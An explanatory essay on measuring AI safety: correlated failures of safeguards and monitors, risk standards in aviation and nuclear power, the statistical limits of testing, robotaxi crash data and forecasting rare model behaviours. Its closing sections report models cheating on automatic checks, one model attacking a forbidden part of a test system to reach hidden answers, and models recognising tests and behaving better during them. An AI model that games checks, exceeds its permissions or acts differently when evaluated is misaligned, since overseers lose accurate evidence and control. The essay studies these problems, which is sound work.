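An average can also depend on events nobody has seen. Suppose one in a billion of the old assistant's failures would cause a trillion dollars of damage. This adds $1,000 to the average harm per failure, fifty times the $20 that an ordinary mistake costs. At 36,500 failures a year, such an event would happen about once in 27,000 years, so the company's records would almost certainly not include one.

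### When safeguards fail together

Developers can try to gain several orders of magnitude at once by combining safeguards. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if two components fail independently, each with probability at most $1/n$, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$. For example, if two independent filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests, only 0.01%, or one in 10,000, get past both. A third such filter would reduce this to one in a million.

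Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both filters. These requests, 0.1% of the total, always get through. The other misses, 0.9% for each filter, are still independent, so the share that passes both filters is about

$$0.1\% + 0.9\% \times 0.9\% \approx 0.11\%.$$

This is about eleven times the figure for independent filters, so the shared weakness removes roughly one order of magnitude of safety. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for one shared reason. A third filter with the same weakness would barely help, because the 0.1% would pass that one too.

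Filters can fail together even if they share no flaw, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose both filters always catch the same 95% of dangerous requests, and each filter independently has a one-in-five chance of missing any request in the remaining 5%. Each filter still misses 1% overall, but both miss 0.2%, which is twenty times the 0.01% we get by multiplying their miss rates. Someone who works out which requests are difficult and sends only those can expect 4% of them to get through, and has about an even chance of at least one success in 17 attempts.

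AI safeguards are likely to have both problems. A company may build its filters and monitors from language models, perhaps from the same model they check. Models trained on much the same text will probably fail on the same inputs, such as requests in a language with little written material online or requests disguised in a code. If the people who labelled the training examples followed one set of guidelines, every filter may miss what those guidelines left out. When the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors, an argument that gets the model to do something harmful may well lead the monitor to classify that action as harmless.

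Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several different models to detect malicious inputs, but models from different companies can still share training data and weaknesses. Their other example, a self-driving car that detects objects with a camera, radar and a laser scanner, is more convincing because the sensors rely on different physics. Fog that blinds a camera affects radar much less. The closest equivalent for an AI agent might be to combine a language-model filter with a plain rule that blocks all connections to outside computers, since wording that gets past the filter has no effect on the rule.

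Aircraft manufacturers are expected to check that failures are independent. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends looking for equipment installed so close together that one fault could damage its neighbours, for outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and for errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several components at once. If a shared cause remains, backup systems can fail together. In 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

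A developer can check filters in a similar way by running both on the same dangerous requests. Out of 10,000 requests, two independent filters that each miss 1% should both miss about one, while the filters with the shared flaw would both miss about eleven. This test finds only weaknesses that affect the sampled requests, but it is much better than multiplying miss rates from separate tests.

### Aviation, nuclear power and bridges

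Aviation has probably the best-known numerical safety standard. A failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour or less. The FAA traces this figure to British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. A new aircraft should therefore have fewer than one severe accident from system faults per ten million flight hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each.

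The standard came from two rough estimates and a round number, not from a billion hours of testing. The FAA says the values have stayed the same because aircraft designed under the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. The guidance allows less serious failures to happen more often, up to about $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about $10^{-5}$ for one that significantly increases the crew's workload.

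The FAA also limits how manufacturers can use the number. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The figures apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. For design errors in systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can instead follow a disciplined process of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the system meets them.

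An AI model's mistakes resemble design errors more than failures from worn-out parts. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that causes a failure in one copy may cause it in millions. A developer who promises "aviation-level safety" and cites $10^{-9}$ is using a number meant for a different kind of failure.

Progress in aviation was also slow. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak says that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall by roughly two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold fall over 50 years averages about 9% a year. If AI failure rates fell at that pace, total failures would still rise if use grew by more than about 10% a year.

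Barak thinks AI safety is harder because developers don't have 50 years and can't track a single outcome, such as whether the plane landed safely. In his view, a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can apply human intelligence.

Nuclear power safety is usually measured by how often core damage occurs, meaning that a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. In 1997, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, proposed using an objective of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years ($10^{-4}$) in decisions about individual plants. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, explains that this figure stands in for the risk of death from cancer years after an accident. A second figure, $10^{-5}$ a year for a large early release of radioactive material, stands in for the risk of death soon after an accident. The NRC chose both figures to leave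 some margin below the harm it ultimately wanted to limit.

The aviation standard is a rate per flight hour and the core damage standard is a rate per year, so the 100,000-fold difference between their numbers doesn't make the aviation standard 100,000 times stricter. A year has 8,760 hours, so the British allowance of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures comes to about $9 \times 10^{-4}$ per year for an aircraft that flies continuously. That is about nine times the NRC's objective for core damage. It doesn't follow that flying is more dangerous than running a reactor, since the accidents differ and no aircraft flies all year.

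Here too, the expected number of accidents depends on exposure, meaning how many reactors run and for how long. A US study from the 1970s, the Rasmussen report, put the chance of a core melt at around one in 20,000 reactor-years. According to *Nuclear Safety*, this meant about one core melt every 40 years for the roughly 500 reactors on the worldwide list at the time. At the NRC's objective of one in 10,000, the same number of reactors would have one every 20 years.

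Safety at US reactors has improved over several decades. The NRC reports that the average number of significant events per year has been almost zero for more than 25 years. Estimates of core-damage frequency have also fallen a great deal since early studies of individual plants. But that comparison, as the NRC notes, covers only accidents that begin inside the plant. Outside hazards, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, can add significantly to the risk.

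Dalrymple and colleagues cite a fall in bridge collapses from about 25% in the 1870s to a later rate of less than 0.4% per decade. This is at least a sixtyfold improvement, or just under two orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers new bridges in their first years and the second appears to cover bridges of all ages. The later figure comes from work published in 2014, so the improvement may have taken more than a century. The five or six orders of magnitude that Russell wants from AI would be extraordinary by comparison.

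### A numerical limit for AI

Russell derives his target from nuclear power. He reasons that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's (2025) summary of a podcast interview with him explicitly gives the upper figure as an annual risk. His figure for meltdowns is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's objective for core damage at a single reactor. This barely weakens his argument, because extinction is so much worse than a meltdown that an even larger gap between the two limits would be easy to defend.

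It is much less clear how far AI is from the target. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity from AI at 25%, and Google's Sundar Pichai puts it at 10%. These are personal judgements with no stated time period. If we spread 10% evenly over a century, the risk is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times the looser end of Russell's target and a million times the stricter end. Russell gives the same range. If we spread it over ten years, the risk is about 1% a year, and AI is one million to ten million times too dangerous. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected estimates of this kind and separated the risk over 50 years, the risk over ten years, and the risk per event, such as a particular invention.

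Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about what people tolerate, but Boeing could base its estimate on records of millions of flights, and there is no record of AI catastrophes on this scale.

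Russell's target is also extremely demanding per task. Suppose a service performs 100 million tasks a day, each with the same independent chance of causing extinction. To keep the yearly chance of extinction below one in 100 million, the chance per task must be below about one in 3.7 billion billion. Test runs could not confirm a rate that low, so anyone who claims to meet the target needs to explain why the system can't cause extinction at all, or could do so only through several unlikely steps.

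Koessler and colleagues propose risk thresholds for smaller disasters too. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A company would set the limit before estimating the risk, which makes it harder to accept whatever estimate it gets.

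Such a limit has to specify which harms count and over what period. Koessler's group describes how US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards in a rocket launch: flying debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the stated limit more than tripled. For AI, a 12-month period would fit how companies plan. But developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a yearly limit could miss an attack that a model had helped to prepare.

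Other industries differ widely in the risks they accept, so there is no obvious number to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the group cites a survey in which the acceptable probability ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-11}$ per year, a difference of five orders of magnitude, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators don't rely on a single cut-off. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. British regulators require operators to reduce risks between these limits until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

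The main objection to all these limits, which Koessler's group accepts, is that nobody can yet estimate the quantity they would restrict. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand how the systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers and society's weak points. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. To reduce this temptation, the group suggests splitting an estimate into stages with different assessors, so that none of them controls the final figure. One would judge how much a model helps someone plan a biological weapon, another how much it helps them acquire the materials, and so on.

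For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map how an ability could lead to harm, and finally work out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded that level. It would base day-to-day decisions on tests of the model's abilities, because testing abilities is easier than estimating risk.

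Capability thresholds resemble the NRC's use of core damage as a stand-in for cancer deaths. But scientists can calculate roughly how much radioactive material a damaged core might release and how many people it would harm. To estimate the deaths that could result from a model that can explain a step in making a pathogen, someone has to guess how many people would try to make one, how many would fail even with the model's help, and how well society would respond. Capability thresholds therefore still require an estimate, but a company can make it once, in advance and with outside experts, instead of in a hurry before each release.

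Regulators can also make rules that don't specify a probability. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds. Instead, it requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to isolate a model from outside networks during tests, or to show that staff can shut it down within a minute. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". They could begin with consequences that people can count, such as leaked files or unauthorised payments, and require design features or demonstrations for the rest.

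## How much safety testing can show

People can count leaked files and unauthorised payments, but a count of zero is harder to interpret. If a developer runs 3,000 test tasks without a leak, the result limits how often leaks can happen, provided that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. Even then, leaks could still happen, and the limit is often much weaker than the safety claim it has to support.

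### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To get a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

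$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, as it was for the delivery robot's trial approaches. A bound of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tests, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would need about 474,000 tests to support the one-in-100,000 bound.

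The 95% means that testers who always use this method will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular system is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

The same formula shows how a safety margin can shrink without anyone noticing. In an invented example, a company tolerates one failure in a million tasks and runs 10,000 tests on each new model. Its first model fails once in ten million tasks, which leaves a tenfold margin. Each later model fails ten times as often as the one before.

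| Model | Failure rate | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests | Failures a day at 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-7}$ | 99.9% | 10 |
| 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 99% | 100 |
| 3 | $10^{-5}$ | 90% | 1,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-4}$ | 37% | 10,000 |
| 5 | $10^{-3}$ | less than 0.01% | 100,000 |

The third model fails a hundred times as often as the first and ten times as often as the company's limit allows, but it still has about a 90% chance of passing every test. If it did, its test report would look the same as the first model's. The company would need 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the third model fail at least once.

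### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when aircraft began to rely on software. By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation standard of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways someone might try to avoid such a long test.

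Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, so in one sense a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs are unpredictable, and those that trigger a fault arrive at some average rate. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculated an average wait of about 1.1 million years until the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

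Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the less often a bug causes a failure, the longer it takes testers to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

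The expected test time is shorter for systems that make few decisions. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone also has to check whether each answer is correct.

Experience with similar systems can supply some of the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

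$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to watch a billion first. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million has to believe before the test begins that the program can run for close to a million hours without failing.

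Such a strong belief is difficult to justify. A company might argue that its development method has always worked. If the method has produced $n$ safe products out of $n$, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next product is also safe is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine successes this is 10/11, so there is a 9% chance that the tenth product misses its target. Even this estimate depends on all the products being alike in the relevant ways, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They also found that combining a good track record with a failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

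A safety margin like the beam's is also hard to build into software, which usually fails because of an unusual combination of events rather than too high a load. Proofs can add evidence of safety, but a proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that their basic message still held after two decades. They said the limit on what testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and they rejected the common reading that testing can never support claims beyond one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification works in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. By 2011, faster computers had made enormous simulated tests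 possible, and these are even easier for a language model because developers can copy it at will. But a longer simulated test doesn't show that the simulation is accurate, or that the program marking the answers catches every failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggested asking how likely it is that a program has no faults. If we have good grounds to be 99.9% sure of this, the chance that a fault causes a failure is at most 0.1%, however long the program runs. This probability suits proofs much better than a failure rate does. It could apply to a short gatekeeper program, but probably not to a large neural network, which nobody expects to be fault-free. They also complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false.

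### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Driverless cars are neural-network systems with a long public record of use, and crashes per mile is a natural measure of their safety. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety* how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

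Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, they would have to drive about five billion miles, with more than 40 deaths, before the data could show that they were safer. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the RAND report's argument that we will need measures besides side-by-side comparisons.

Large improvements in common kinds of crash are much easier to detect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a rate 82% lower. Its rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was also 82% lower, and its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

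That last figure rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exact and use 95% confidence intervals, as Waymo does on its charts, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. The reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%, which makes the cars between about seven and ninety times safer. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo's best estimate for serious injuries supports this, but for injuries of any kind the cars are between five and six times safer.

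The comparison depends on choices about the human data. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a government estimate. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its figure for all injuries but not in its figure for serious injuries, where a correction would probably make its cars look better. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

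Several comparisons have found roughly similar reductions in crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, injury crashes per mile were 81% lower than for human drivers. The reduction for crashes of all severities was 68% overall, but it varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, the crash rate was 4% higher than for people.

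Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars over 25 million miles with claims for human-driven cars. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars. Many people drive old cars with fewer safety features, but this explains little of the difference, because Waymo's claims were still 90% lower than those for recent models.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Average American drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and the difference between three and one could easily be luck. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, an older post from when Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman called the company's claim to be saving lives disingenuous. He estimated that at that pace Waymo would need perhaps 20 years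 without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, thinks the general question is still open and that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposite view, but grants that some of the analysis has come only from Waymo's own researchers. The evidence now seems strong enough to settle the question for injuries in the places where Waymo drives. It doesn't settle it for deaths, for snowy cities, or for other companies' cars. According to Axios, companies report their data so inconsistently that there is no common measure, and IIHS considers current data collection inadequate for continuous safety monitoring.

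### What would count as a mile for a language model?

Driving safety can be measured in crashes per mile because a mile is a fixed length, odometers record it, people and machines drive the same roads, and serious crashes are hard to overlook. AI agents that use a language model to answer e-mail, write programs or make payments have no comparable measure.

A developer could count failures per task, but tasks change as models improve. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 steps and its usual task takes one step, it fails on one task in 10,000. When users start giving it 100-step projects, it fails on about one task in 100, even though its error rate per step hasn't changed. Counting failures per step removes this effect but treats reading a calendar the same as transferring money. Counting failures per word or per hour has the same fault, and a faster model also does more in an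 hour.

The failures are also harder to count. Police and insurers record crashes, but someone whose agent has leaked a file may never find out. Usually only the company knows how many tasks its agents performed, and for many tasks there is no record of how often people fail at them.

An incident rate can mislead even when both the number of incidents and the amount of use are available. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents with driverless cars by the distance the cars had driven and got 1.67 per million miles, close to the human rate of about 2.1 reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents came from several places and included near misses and software errors, while the miles came only from California. The study warns against taking the comparison at face value. For language models, outsiders would have to calculate such rates from even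 less compatible records.

A company can still define a narrow unit, such as one payment of up to $100 by an agent with fixed permissions, and keep it the same across models. The resulting rate would be meaningful, but it would cover only a small part of what the agent does.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Ordinary tests record only whether a system failed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so testers can also measure the probability of a bad answer, even when the model gives a good one. Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, used these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to forecast failures in much larger samples than they had tested.

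They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query in a sample of $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten worst queries in a test and use the formula to predict the worst query in a bigger sample.

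A risk can emerge quickly as the number of queries grows. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of one in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have one in ten. A tester who collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

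To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to elicit instructions for making it. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in this experiment, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside that range must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the worst ten, underestimated it 72% of the time.

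Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the group collected 100 or more answers to each query and searched them for a key word. It correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, asking each query once gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

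The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The group checked them only on samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but companies handle billions of queries a day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query more efficiently and then calculates the chance that a future batch contains a query whose risk is above a chosen level. The experiment used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with 30% of the total serving as tests and 70% as later use. The forecast covered little more than twice as many queries as the tests, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for several orders of magnitude more queries.

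Averaging over random answers doesn't help when a model always gives the same answer to the same input and fails on very few inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in small transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model's preferred next token would be one particular, unlikely token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and they chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

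One kind of method, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the event more likely and corrects for the bias. If a sampler makes every input that causes the event 10,000 times more common, and the event then occurs in 1% of runs, its true probability is 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how each input token affects the output, to find inputs likely to cause the event.

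The other kind works from the model's internal numbers, without needing to find an input that causes the event. Just before a model chooses a token, it represents the text as a list of numbers. Wu and Hilton split each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real lists into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

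Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, the search may find no such inputs, and the estimate will be zero. Methods that use the model's internal numbers might eventually help in such cases, but these experiments didn't test them on secret passwords.

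The accuracy figures also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that nobody has those probabilities for a real failure, and proposes scores that don't need the adjustment. It also estimates a rare probability in stages. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has occurred, the probability of all six is one in a million, yet each stage is common enough to measure. This still requires a measure of how close the model is to failing, which is easy to define when the failure is a single token but not when it is "helps someone commit fraud".

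### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on one in 1,000 of those tasks, these failures add $10^{-5}$ to the overall failure rate. A million passed tests on the other 99% would not reveal them. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and a general-purpose model has many more kinds of user. The problem is worse if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one.

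A hundred versions of one question also provide less evidence than a hundred independent tests. Developers often build large test sets by having a model reword a smaller number of scenarios. If 10,000 items come from 100 scenarios, and a system handles either all the versions of a scenario or none, a perfect score provides only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.03%. Real test sets probably fall between these extremes, and a developer can estimate where by checking how much past failures cluster within scenarios.

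A failure rate may not be meaningful when someone is deliberately attacking the system. A prompt that would turn up once in a billion random queries can work every time for an attacker who has found it. A patient attacker can also succeed with an unreliable prompt. If it works once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to break the system is a more informative measure than the failure rate.

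Finally, test results apply only to the version that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. To be sure that reliability hasn't fallen, someone has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A new AI model changes far more than a repair does. If a company replaces its model every few months, each one may be retired before it has completed enough tasks to support a strong claim about its reliability.

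Waymo has this difficulty too, and mostly combines the miles from all its software versions. At the combined rate, a new version that has driven ten million miles would be expected to have had about 0.1 crashes with a serious injury or death. If it were ten times more dangerous, the expected number would be about 1.1, but there would still be a one-in-three chance of no such crashes. A tenfold loss of safety could therefore go unnoticed for ten million miles, even in the best-measured case.

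Counting injury crashes of all kinds would give an earlier warning. The company should expect about seven in ten million miles, and a tenfold rise to 67 would be obvious. This works only if minor and serious crashes increase together, which is plausible for cars because the same driving mistakes cause both. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, since it can rise before the first harmful answer appears. Nobody has yet shown that this probability predicts serious harm as reliably as minor crashes predict serious ones.

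## Experiments on safety measures as models become more capable

Developers and outside researchers repeat their safety experiments when a new model appears. Much of the recent evidence comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 and the more capable GPT-6 Astra from September. Astra behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. But these good results are harder to trust because Astra's written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test, and gave monitors less information.

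### Optimising an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. People can't grade millions of answers, so the score often comes from a second network, called a reward model, that imitates human ratings. Training can then push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. They needed a true score for comparison, but enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. Both scores rose at first. With further optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell.

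They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. A simple way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. The gain in the true score then followed the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has vanished at twice that distance. For the best of $n$ answers, $d^2$ is about $\ln n - 1$. If the true score peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula would have the whole gain disappear at the best of about five million. With reinforcement learning the curve was $R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, for which the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

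Larger reward models reduced the decline. Language models of two sizes reached their peak scores after a similar amount of optimisation, so the decline depended more on the amount of optimisation than on the size of the language model. The experiment's main limitation is that its "true" score also came from a neural network. Großmann cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that optimising a stand-in for the true reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

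Models also get rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and they can sometimes satisfy the check without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this kind of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was highest for GPT-5.4, at 14.1%, followed by 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8%, the lowest rate, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributes much of the difference to how the companies trained their models. Gao's curves describe a fixed reward, but developers can improve the reward from one model to the next, so a more capable model may cheat less.

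OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using very hard hacking exercises, in which OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had built no training tasks specifically for this test. However, the result covers only two planted services, and Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the exercise was impossible on purpose.

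### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and never misbehaves in those, while in the other tests it fails as often as in real use, at a rate $q$. Testers will then measure

$$(1-a)\,q.$$

If the model recognises half the tests, the real failure rate is twice the measured one. At 90% it is ten times as high, and at 99% a hundred times. Evaluation awareness therefore has little effect on the measured rate at first, but can make it several orders of magnitude too low once the model recognises nearly all the tests.

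Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single training run. By the formula above, if a model recognised 20.6% of tests, its real failure rate would be at most about a quarter higher than the measured rate. The speed of the rise is more worrying than the level. Such figures may also understate awareness, because they usually count only cases in which the model's reasoning mentions the test, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

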